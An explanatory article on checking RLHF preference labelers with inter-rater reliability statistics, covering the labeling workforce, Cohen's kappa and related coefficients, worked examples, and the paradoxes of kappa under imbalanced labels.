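# Inter-rater reliability as a check on human preference labelers in RLHF: Cohen's kappa, drift over time, and its limits

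## Preference labelers and the problem of checking their work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to state as a rule a computer could apply, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. They pay people, called preference labelers or just labelers, to read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Together, the labelers make many thousands of these comparisons.

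Careless choices make poor training data, so developers check the labelers. One common check is inter-rater reliability, the degree to which people who judge the same items independently reach the same judgments. Its best-known statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how often two labelers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa dates from 1960, and psychologists and researchers who sort texts into categories relied on such measures long before RLHF. Unlike most of the material they worked on, preference labels usually have no correct answer to compare a labeler's choice with.

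### From a choice to a trained model

Preference labelers work on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses. Zhao's university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (2026) gives an easy example, in which the prompt asks how to make pasta from scratch. One response starts with flour, eggs and salt, and the other tells the user to buy pasta at the store. Almost anyone would choose the first. A classroom exercise in the same lecture is closer to the difficult cases labelers face. The prompt asks for a two- or three-sentence explanation of opportunity cost for a high school student. One response is complete and correct but reads like a textbook, while the other is short and plain and uses the price of a lunch as its example. A sensible person could defend either choice.

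What the labeler records varies with the interface. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that has no tie option, so the labeler has to favor one response. In some projects the labeler also chats with the model, and the conversation continues from the response they picked. Developers commonly discard the finer gradations before training and keep only which response the labeler chose. Lambert points out that this label is relative, so it still carries information about which response is better when both are correct or both are wrong.

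The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. At first its numbers mean nothing. Training adjusts it, pair after pair, so that the chosen response tends to get a higher number than the rejected one, and so that a wide gap between the numbers corresponds to a choice that labelers would make almost every time. After enough pairs the reward model can score responses that no labeler has seen. Developers then have the language model answer new prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from where it started. The improved model writes new responses, labelers compare those, and the cycle can begin again. (A newer technique, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts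 the language model on the pairs themselves. It needs the same labels.)

The reward model has no access to a labeler's reasons. It learns whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones, intended or not. As Zhao notes, if labelers systematically prefer longer or more polite responses, the reward model will score those responses higher. A habit shared by a few dozen people can therefore affect how a product behaves for millions of users, which is the practical reason for checking labels before training on them.

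### The workforce

By Zhao's account, about 40 contractors labeled data for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that did much to establish RLHF. A developer can get to know 40 people and read a good part of their work. Reporting from 2025 and 2026 describes a much larger labeling operation that developers mostly do not run themselves.

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a report for the Dutch research center SOMO, Silva traced at least 30 intermediary companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract people to serve a client. Others are platforms where large pools of independent contractors take work by the task or project. On crowdwork platforms of this kind, pay can depend on whether the client approves the result. "Data work" also includes tasks other than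 preference labeling, such as cleaning datasets and labeling images for self-driving cars, so this figure gives only a loose bound on the number of preference labelers.

The same caution applies to the head counts. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a startup that recruits professionals to write, review and grade model outputs, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and it lists OpenAI and Anthropic among Mercor's clients. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting companies, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025), but the true number is not public. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, quoting Business Insider, reports that a single Mercor project for Meta had more than 5,000 people at its peak. That figure came from two people who worked on the project, and Mercor called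 the information "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong.

Pay for this work varies widely. Mint reports rates of up to $150 an hour for poets and $250 for a dermatologist. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan data worker who earned about $230 a month before tax at Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. Companies monitor workers closely at both ends of the market. Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from handing the judging to another AI, and an organizer whom Arends interviewed described accuracy scores and productivity metrics that affect workers' income and continued employment. Measures of labeler quality therefore matter outside research, since they may affect whether someone gets another contract.

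The workforce is also unstable. Sama announced in April 2026 that it would lay off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi after Meta ended its engagement there. In 2024 Google dropped Appen, a vendor whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini, and Silva records that the work was to go to new suppliers. Conditions can also change within a project. A freelancer in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task as the project's workforce tripled, and that pay was withheld for tasks that ran over. One person's account cannot show how common this is. But between a check of label quality in March and another in June, the labelers, their deadlines or both may have changed.

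The developer typically observes this work only indirectly. In the arrangement Lambert describes, the buyer and vendor agree on instructions, often long documents full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract, worth about half a million dollars, might run for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Outsiders have even less information. Amazon, Google and Meta declined in 2025 to disclose which human labeling services they used, according to Silva. Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. It is also unknown how much the newest models rely on human labels relative to judgments from other AI systems.

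### Why preference labels have no answer key

In older labeling work, checking was fairly simple in principle. A supervisor who knew whether a photograph showed a cat could count a labeler's mistakes. Some chatbot tasks can still be checked this way. A sum is right or wrong, and a short program can verify that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, so developers can build preference pairs for such tasks automatically. That tends to leave people with the comparisons that no program can settle.

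In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. One rhymes neatly, while the other is looser and has a joke about the fish's three-second memory. He says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. On that account, even a more diligent developer could not write an answer key. If one existed, the developer could train on it and would hardly need the labelers.

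In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a study of how to monitor and pay preference labelers, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that some share of the whole population would prefer the first response in each pair, and they treat a careful labeler's choice as one draw from that population. Suppose 60 in 100 careful people would choose the first of two poems. The 40 who choose the second have made no error, and their choices are part of what the developer wants to learn. If a labeler clicks on the second poem without reading either, that label is identical to the honest choices of the 40. An inspector can't distinguish the two cases from a single label and needs some pattern across many labels. In Liu and colleagues' account, tiredness or lack of expertise can produce poor labels without any bad intent.

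Even a perfect labeler could not label some pairs reliably. Zhao lists the prompt "Tell me about Python", which one person reads as being about a programming language and another as being about a snake, and pairs in which both responses contain invented facts but the labeler still has to pick one. Contradictory labels on such items are evidence about the items more than about the labelers.

An obvious remedy is to have an expert label a sample of the same pairs and see which labelers disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues call this the workhorse of quality control in the industry, but they object that the expert has preferences too. A labeler who disagrees with the expert on the goldfish poems may be careless, or may simply like rhyme. The more a task depends on taste, the more labels an inspector has to compare to tell a careless labeler from one with different tastes. The objection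 is much weaker for a question about drug doses, where the expert knows something the labeler should have known.

Developers could also judge the labels by the performance of the model trained on them. This is sensible for the dataset as a whole, and it is roughly what the buyers in Lambert's account do when they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week of a contract, but it doesn't work for judging individual labelers. The reward model learns from everyone's labels mixed together, and developers score the final model on dozens of measures, each of which also depends on the choice of prompts and the details of training. To isolate one labeler's effect, a developer would have to train the system again without that person's labels and then find a difference that is probably smaller than the ordinary variation between two training runs. Liu and colleagues describe the trained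 model's performance as an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for any one labeler's effort, and in a workforce with this much turnover, the labeler may have left before the developer has the results.

### Reliable, valid and accurate

Reliability is the degree to which judgments match when the same person repeats them or when different people make them independently. To measure agreement between labelers, the developer has two people label the same pairs and counts how often they give the same label. Self-consistency, also called intra-rater reliability, is the degree to which one person makes the same choice when shown a pair again, usually some time later and without being told it is a repeat.

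Validity is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure. If the instructions ask for the more truthful response and a labeler picks the more polished one, the labels are invalid for that purpose, even if the labeler does so consistently. Accuracy is a narrower concept, the share of labels that match a correct answer, and a developer can compute it only where a correct answer exists.

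An invented example shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose labelers A and B judge ten preference pairs on questions of fact. Unlike most preference pairs, these have an answer key, since one response in each pair is correct and the other contains an error. A and B are told to choose the factually correct response, but they are in a hurry and have each fallen into the habit of choosing the longer one. The longer response is correct in six of the ten pairs.

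A and B agree on all ten pairs. Each makes the same ten choices when shown the pairs again a month later, so their self-consistency is also perfect. These labels are excellent by any measure of reliability, but only six of the ten are correct, which is little better than chance. A reward model trained on them would learn to reward length.

Labeler C looks things up and gets nine of the ten pairs right, missing only one where the longer response was correct. C therefore agrees with A on only five pairs, and with B on the same five. A manager without an answer key who ranked the three labelers by their agreement with each other would rank C last, even though C is the most accurate.

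The habit in the example is not far-fetched. Zhao includes a preference for length in a catalog of common biases, together with a preference for confident and formal writing, and advises anyone who monitors agreement to look also for shared biases that high agreement might hide. How often such habits govern real labels is an empirical matter, and the invented figures have no bearing on it. They do establish that perfect reliability is compatible with poor validity. The reverse problem arises with the goldfish poems, where two labelers may both follow the instructions with care and still disagree, so that low agreement is compatible with honest and useful work. (Whether a recorded choice reflects a stable preference at all is a further dispute.)

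Agreement still became a common check because it requires no answer key, expert or finished model. The developer sends some of the pairs to two labelers instead of one, counts the matches, and has a figure within days, though it pays twice for those pairs. The reasoning is also plausible. People who read carefully and apply the same instructions should match more often than people who click at random, so a fall in agreement from one month to the next may mean that labelers have stopped reading carefully. But a change in agreement doesn't by itself show a change in quality. Agreement may also fall because the pairs got harder or because new labelers read the instructions differently. It may rise because the labelers improved or because they settled on the same shortcut as A and B.

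## How Cohen's kappa is calculated

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labelers gave the same label. Two labelers who click at random will still agree on about half of their preference pairs. The agreement expected by chance depends on the task. Artstein and Poesio point out in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that random choices among three labels match on only a third of the items. Raw agreement is therefore hard to compare between projects with different sets of labels.

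Agreement also depends on how often each person uses each label. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland invents an example in which two observers answer yes or no about 100 subjects. One always says no and the other says no 80 times, so they agree on 80 percent of the subjects, even though the first may not have looked at any of them.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Chance agreement, in his sense, is the share of items on which two labelers would match if each labeled independently of the content at their usual rates. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most agreement beyond it that the two could have reached:

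kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Bland's two observers, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is zero.

### Two hundred preference pairs

Suppose two labelers judge the same 200 preference pairs and have to choose response A or response B each time.

| | Labeler 2 chose A | Labeler 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 chose A | 75 | 28 | 103 |
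| Labeler 1 chose B | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| Total | 101 | 99 | 200 |

They match on 75 + 71 = 146 pairs, so raw agreement is 146/200, or 0.73.

Chance agreement is calculated from the totals, which show how often each labeler chose each label (these rates are called the marginals). Labeler 1 chose A 51.5 percent of the time, and labeler 2 chose it 50.5 percent of the time. If their choices were independent, both would choose A on 0.515 × 0.505 = 0.260 of the pairs and B on 0.485 × 0.495 = 0.240. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

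Chance alone would produce about 100 matches, leaving 100 more possible. The labelers achieved 46 of those additional matches.

A kappa of 1 means that the labelers agreed every time, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than expected by chance, given their label distributions. Kappa can be negative, for instance if one labeler has misread the interface and clicks on the worse response. Bland also proves that kappa is always lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the labelers.

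Chance agreement is the agreement that a hypothetical pair of labelers would produce, and different assumptions about that pair lead to different coefficients. The calculation doesn't assume that the actual labelers guessed, and it can't identify which of their 146 matches were lucky. Gwet (2014) explains in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that a table of this kind contains no information about how the labelers reached their judgments.

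In this example the correction does almost nothing. With two labels, if *a* and *b* are the shares of pairs on which each labeler chose A, a little algebra turns chance agreement into

chance agreement = 1/2 + 2 × (*a* − 1/2) × (*b* − 1/2)

This is exactly one half whenever either labeler uses the two labels equally often. Here it is 1/2 + 2 × 0.015 × 0.005, or 0.50015. With one half in Cohen's formula, kappa becomes

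kappa = 2 × raw agreement − 1

and 2 × 0.73 − 1 is indeed 0.46. Preference labeling tends to produce this case if the developer randomizes which response appears as A, because a labeler who judges the content will then choose A about half the time. Kappa is then raw agreement on a stretched scale and adds no information. Two teams, or two months of work, will come out in the same order on either measure. Differences look twice as large in kappa, though: a drop in raw agreement from 0.73 to 0.68 appears as a drop from 0.46 to 0.36. The correction starts to matter when both labelers favor one label, and its effects there are a subject of long dispute.

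### Graded preferences and weighted kappa

Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. If one labeler says "A much better" and the other says "A slightly better", ordinary kappa counts this as a complete disagreement, just as if the second had said "B much better". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit in such cases.

The analyst first gives every combination of two labels a weight for the seriousness of the disagreement, with zero for a match. The next step is to find the average weight in the actual labels and the average weight that chance would produce, given the two label distributions. Then

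weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed weight / average weight expected by chance)

With linear weights, the weight is the number of steps between the two labels on the scale. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. If every mismatch has the same weight, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

Suppose two labelers grade 100 preference pairs on a four-point scale without ties, with these results:

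| | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 15 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A slightly better | 7 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B slightly better | 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| B much better | 1 | 2 | 7 | 15 |

The two labelers agree exactly on 50 pairs, differ by one step on 40, by two steps on 8 and by three on 2. Each labeler used each label 25 times, so chance alone would spread the pairs evenly over the 16 cells.

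- Ordinary kappa: raw agreement is 0.50 and chance agreement 0.25, which gives 0.33.
- Linear weights: the average observed weight is (40 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 100 = 0.62, against 1.25 by chance, which gives 0.50.
- Quadratic weights: the average observed weight is (40 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 2 × 9) / 100 = 0.90, against 2.5 by chance, which gives 0.64.

Kappa ranges from 0.33 to 0.64 on the same labels, depending on how disagreements are weighted. Quadratic weights give the highest figure because most of these disagreements are near misses, which count for little compared with the large disagreements that chance would produce.

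The choice of weights also changes kappa in real data. In a study described in the course notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a health visitor and a family doctor each rated the physical health of 366 patients from poor to excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. The notes advise analysts to choose the weights before seeing the data and to report them. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set the weights, but according to the notes, people probably just use their software's default.

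The statistical argument for quadratic weights, given by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) in *Beyond kappa*, is that if the labels are numbered in order, weighted kappa can be read as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability for numerical scores. That reading requires the steps between labels to be comparable, which is doubtful for preferences. The step from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" has the same weight of one as the step from "A slightly better" to "A much better", even though only the first reverses the winner. In the table, 12 of the 40 one-step disagreements reverse the winner.

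A developer who plans to discard the gradations before training, as many do, can simply merge the two A labels and the two B labels before calculating kappa. The labelers then agree on the winner in 78 of 100 pairs, and kappa is 0.56. This value measures agreement on the labels the reward model will be trained on.

### Other coefficients

Cohen's kappa compares two particular labelers who have judged the same items. Most related statistics use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently, and several can handle more than two labelers.

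**Scott's pi**, from 1955, calculates chance agreement from the two labelers' pooled labels, whereas kappa multiplies their separate rates. The analyst squares the share of all labels that were A, does the same for B and adds the results. In the 200-pair example, 204 of the 400 labels were A, so chance agreement is 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002. Pi can never exceed kappa, and the two are equal when both labelers have the same label distribution. Artstein and Poesio reject some statisticians' advice to use kappa whenever the distributions differ. They argue that kappa's baseline is the chance of a match between these two people, while pi's is the chance of a match between any two people from the same pool, so the choice should depend on which chance the analyst wants to know. A developer whose workforce changes every few months will usually care more about the pool.

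**Fleiss' kappa**, from 1971, extends the pooled approach to several labelers. For each item, the analyst finds the share of all label pairs that match. If two of three labelers choose A and the third chooses B, one pair in three matches, so the item scores 0.33. Raw agreement is the average of these scores. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio found that studies claiming to extend kappa to more than two people often report Fleiss' coefficient, so "kappa" in a report on label quality may refer to either calculation.

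**Krippendorff's alpha** also pools the labels, but the analyst counts disagreements instead of matches:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The number of labels can vary from item to item, and the labels can be categories, ranks or numbers, as long as the analyst can state how far apart any two of them are. For example, if some labels are missing, four preference pairs might have the labels A and A; A, B and B; B and B; and a single A. The last pair is dropped because there is no second label to compare with its one label. That leaves seven labels, three A and four B.

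For each label, the analyst calculates the share of the other labels on the same pair that differ from it. The observed disagreement is the average of these shares. The share is zero for every label on the first and third pairs. On the second pair it is 1 for the A and 1/2 for each of the two Bs, so the shares add up to 2 and their average over seven labels is 2/7. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the seven, whatever pair they came from, will differ, which is 4/7. Alpha is 1 − (2/7)/(4/7), or 0.5.

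**Bennett's S**, from 1954, calculates chance agreement as if every label were equally likely, regardless of how often labelers use each one. With *q* labels, chance agreement is 1/*q*. With two labels it is one half, so S is twice raw agreement minus one. Gwet lists five other authors or teams who independently arrived at the same coefficient and gave it different names, one of them before Bennett. Randolph's free-marginal kappa applies the idea to any number of labelers.

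The standard objection to S, which goes back to Scott, is that adding labels nobody uses will raise it. If the interface in the 200-pair example had included a tie button that neither labeler ever pressed, chance agreement would fall to one third and S would rise from 0.46 to about 0.6. Gwet replies that a researcher who adds dummy categories for this purpose is guilty of malpractice, and that statistics don't need to be designed to prevent it. That is fair for deliberate manipulation, but a developer might add a tie button for good reasons and then see S rise without any change in the labels.

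**Gwet's AC1** calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, if *p* is the pooled share of A, chance agreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). (For *q* labels, it is the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over all labels, divided by *q* − 1.) It is one half when the labels are used equally often and shrinks toward zero as one label comes to dominate, whereas chance agreement in pi and kappa grows toward one. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presents AC1 as a more stable alternative for cases in which kappa gives strange results, but other statisticians dispute this. AC2 is the weighted version for graded labels.

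The table below compares these coefficients on the 200-pair example and on an example from Artstein and Poesio's survey. In the survey's example, two labelers sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70 utterances. One labels 30 as statements, and the other labels 40. The survey gives the values for kappa, pi and S, and the other two follow from the formulas above.

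| Coefficient | Basis of chance agreement | 200 preference pairs | 100 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each labeler's own label distribution | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Scott's pi | Pooled label distribution | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled, with a small-sample correction | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Bennett's S | Equal chance for every label | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Pooled, but lower when one label dominates | 0.46 | 0.45 |

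When labelers use A and B about equally often, the choice among chance models hardly matters. In preference labeling, the choice usually depends on which labelers have judged the same items. Forty labelers, roughly the number who worked on InstructGPT, form 780 different pairings. If a developer sends each of 1,000 preference pairs to two randomly chosen labelers, any two labelers will share about 1.3 items on average, too few for a meaningful Cohen's kappa.

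Pooled coefficients avoid this, because they need some items to be labeled more than once, but not by the same people each time. Krippendorff's alpha is the natural default for a pipeline in which many labelers rarely share items. Fleiss' kappa does nearly as well if every item in the overlap set (the items that go to more than one labeler) receives the same number of labels, and Bland notes that an extension exists for varying numbers. S and AC1 also have usable versions for several labelers. Gwet recommends keeping even the items with a single label in the calculation, because they help to establish how often labelers use each label, though they can't show agreement, and dropping them can waste a lot of data. A free software package, documented in Gwet (2019), *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)*, computes most of these coefficients, with or without weights, so a developer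 can check whether the choice makes any difference.

A pooled figure has an obvious cost. It describes the workforce as a whole, and one careless labeler among forty will barely move it.

### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Reports often describe kappa values in words, such as "moderate agreement" for 0.46. These labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values below zero poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect.

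Landis and Koch, two biostatisticians, included the bands as a minor convenience in a paper on a general method for analyzing agreement. In their example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients, for kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for such values, so they offered divisions that they called "clearly arbitrary" but useful as "benchmarks" for discussing that one example. They didn't derive the cutoffs from data or tie them to the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

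The bands spread without the warning, and by 1999 Banerjee and colleagues observed that they had become standards in the literature. They suggested calling values above about 0.75 excellent, those below about 0.40 poor, and those in between fair to good. Bland prefers a third version, which calls 0.61 to 0.80 "good", partly because he thinks "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. Researchers who use Krippendorff's alpha are commonly much stricter. They want at least 0.80, accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and discard anything lower. Agreement in the 200-pair example is therefore moderate, fair to good, or too low to use, depending on which convention the developer adopts.

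Fixed bands also don't account for the design of the task. The four-point example above is "fair" without weights, "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones. The number of labels can also change the band, even without weights. Suppose two people sort items that have correct answers, and each is right 85 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa will be about 0.49 with two equally common labels and about 0.69 with ten, a whole band higher for equally accurate work. Bland thinks that what counts as good agreement depends on how the judgments will be used. Preference labels are used to train a reward model, and none of these cutoffs was designed for that purpose.

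## How the correction for chance distorts kappa

Besides choosing between two responses, preference labelers often do other tasks, such as flagging harmful responses. If most responses are harmless, "no" will be far more common than "yes". In 1990 two medical researchers, Feinstein and Cicchetti, described two odd results that such imbalances can produce. Kappa can be close to zero for two people who agree nine times in ten, and it can rise when the rates at which they answer "yes" move apart. Statisticians still disagree about whether these results are faults in kappa or are correct but surprising.

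### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose two labelers check the same two batches of 1,000 responses for harm. The first batch comes from conversations in which testers tried to provoke the model, and the second comes from everyday use.

| | Provoked batch | Everyday batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 450 | 10 |
| Neither flagged | 450 | 890 |
| Only labeler 1 flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Only labeler 2 flagged | 50 | 50 |
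| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The labelers match on 900 responses in each batch. In the provoked batch, each labeler flags half the responses, so chance would produce 500 matches. The labelers exceed that by 400, out of a possible 500. In the everyday batch, each labeler flags only 6 percent, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, or about 887 matches. The labelers exceed that by about 13, out of a possible 113. If they had disagreed on 13 more responses while flagging at the same rates, kappa would have been about zero.

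Kappas of exactly zero occur in practice. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models on a list of attributes. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. The first zero arises when one rater gives every item the same score. The raters then agree only on items where the other rater also uses that score, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance. The kappa of 0.000 in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) has the same cause, as does the zero in Bland's example of the observer who always says no.

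The kappa of zero for 14 matches out of 14 has a different cause. Complete agreement normally gives a kappa of 1, but if both raters give every item the same score, chance agreement is also 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is then undefined, so the reported zero is presumably a convention of the software or the researchers.

### Higher kappa when habits diverge

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates the other paradox with two invented experiments. In each, two people answer yes or no about 100 items and agree on 60.

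| | Similar habits | Different habits |
|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 45 | 25 |
| Both said no | 15 | 35 |
| Only labeler 1 said yes | 15 | 35 |
| Only labeler 2 said yes | 25 | 5 |
| Total yes, labeler 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Total yes, labeler 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Kappa doubles when labeler 2 says yes 30 times instead of 70, with labeler 1 saying yes 60 times in both cases. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is above one half when both people lean toward the same answer and below it when they lean in opposite directions. Here chance agreement falls from 0.54 to 0.46, so the same 60 matches give a higher kappa. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) establishes the general result that, for a given level of raw agreement, kappa is lower for judges with similar label distributions than for judges with different ones.

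Gwet expects most researchers to want the higher coefficient for the pair with similar habits, but the counts allow a less alarming interpretation. With similar habits, labeler 1 said yes to 45 of the 70 items that labeler 2 said yes to, or 64 percent, barely above labeler 1's overall rate of 60 percent. With different habits, the figure is 25 of 30, or 83 percent. Labeler 2 is much stricter in the second case, but the two have more similar ideas about which items most deserve a yes, and the higher kappa reflects that. Kappa doesn't show that they are applying different standards, so a developer also has to compare the label distributions.

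### Two proposed repairs

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed an adjusted kappa in 1993. They first measure the two kinds of imbalance. The prevalence index is the number of items on which both labelers said yes, minus the number on which both said no, divided by the total. The bias index is the difference between the two labelers' rates of saying yes. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, usually shortened to PABAK, is the kappa that would result if both indices were zero, which makes it Bennett's S under another name. For two labels, ordinary kappa is

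kappa = (PABAK − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

Both paradoxes follow from this equation. Unless agreement is perfect, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it.

To make the adjustment by hand, an analyst replaces the two agreement counts with their average and does the same for the two disagreement counts. In the everyday batch, the agreement counts of 10 and 890 both become 450. The adjusted table is therefore identical to the provoked batch's table, and PABAK is 0.80. This makes the result easy to compare across batches, but the adjusted table contains 450 shared flags when the labelers made only ten.

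*RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give Indian users, uses PABAK to measure agreement among the validators who checked its translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The validators judged nearly every translation acceptable. *RupeeBias* reports PABAK values from 0.97 to 1.00 and omits Cohen's kappa as uninformative. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so these values can't show whether the validators would have recognized a bad translation.

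Another objection to S comes from Gwet. With two labels, S is zero whenever people agree on half the items, and he thinks that much agreement should score above zero. He also argues that chance agreement should be lower when most items fall into one cell of the table, as it is in his AC1. In the everyday batch, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and AC1 is 0.89. For the two experiments with 60 matches, AC1 is 0.27 with similar habits and 0.21 with different ones, the order Gwet considers sensible.

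AC1 also has some empirical support. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, argues for AC1 using interviews in which nine raters assessed 67 patients for personality disorders. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, in which several raters answered yes-or-no questions and AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 when samples are small and one label dominates. This stability helps a developer with a small overlap set, but it doesn't show that AC1 measures what the developer wants to know.

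### The case for a low kappa

Between them, the two labelers flagged 110 responses in the everyday batch, but they both flagged only 10 of those. If the developer is collecting flags to find harmful responses, this is a serious failure, and agreeing on 890 harmless responses doesn't make up for it. Kappa is only 0.11, which reflects the failure, but PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, high enough to hide it.

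If two labelers each flagged 60 of the 1,000 responses at random, without reading any, they would match on about 887, and their kappa would be about zero. But their PABAK would be about 0.77 and their AC1 about 0.87, nearly the same as the 0.89 of the labelers who did read the responses.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that when there is no association between two raters' judgments, kappa is zero but AC1 can be positive or negative. They attribute the difference to the baseline, which is the expected rate of agreement for kappa and of disagreement for AC1. In the everyday batch, AC1's chance term of 0.113 is the rate at which two people who each flagged 6 percent at random would disagree. If raw agreement stays fixed while labels become more unbalanced, AC1 therefore rises and kappa falls. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that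 AC1's chance term can't exceed one half, even if some of the evaluators are classifying at random.

Vach and Gerke also warn against using Landis and Koch's terms for kappa to describe AC1 values. On that scale, the everyday batch would be "almost perfect" by AC1 and "slight" by kappa. A team that switches to AC1 after a disappointing kappa and keeps the old terms will report better agreement even though the labels are the same.

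Gwet has an answer to the complaint about missed flags. He regards agreement coefficients as summary measures, and he says that a researcher who cares about one category should calculate agreement for that category. Cicchetti and Feinstein had raised the same need in 1990. For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure is

agreement on yes = 2 × (number both labeled yes) / (labeler 1's yes total + labeler 2's yes total)

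with the corresponding formula for no. In the provoked batch, both figures are 0.90. In the everyday batch, agreement on "no" is 1,780/1,880, or 0.95, and agreement on "yes" is 20/120, or 0.17. A reader who sees those two figures knows at once that the labelers can't agree on what is harmful, which no single coefficient would reveal.

The figures also weaken the claim that the low kappa is only an artifact. When two labelers flag items at the same rate, kappa is the probability that one flags an item the other has flagged, minus that rate, all divided by one minus the rate. Here that is (0.167 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 0.11. Kappa is low because a flag from one labeler raises the probability of a flag from the other only from 6 percent to 17 percent.

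For harm flags, then, the defenders of kappa have the better argument, since the rare label is usually the reason for measuring agreement. But measuring agreement on a rare label takes many doubly labeled responses. It took 1,000 to get 60 flags from each person. An overlap set of 100 would produce about six, and one more or one fewer match would change the result a great deal. Kappa has the same problem, although its single value makes this less obvious. Publishing the four counts is easy and lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

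### When almost every verdict is the same

Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, faced an extreme form of this problem. They automatically planted and labeled faults in records of simulated household tasks, and three people then checked whether the labels were right. The audit covered synthetic labels rather than preference data, but a developer who asks labelers to approve existing work will get the same kind of verdicts.

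Of the 470 verdicts, 98.1 percent confirmed the label. The other nine were "uncertain", and no one called a label wrong. Raw agreement was 100 percent on one set of 75 shared records and 90 percent on another set of 50, while Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 across sessions. Zuniga and colleagues attribute the low values to the imbalance in verdicts. They rely mainly on raw agreement and the distribution of verdicts, describe kappa as "a conservative lower bound", and conclude that the labels are reliable.

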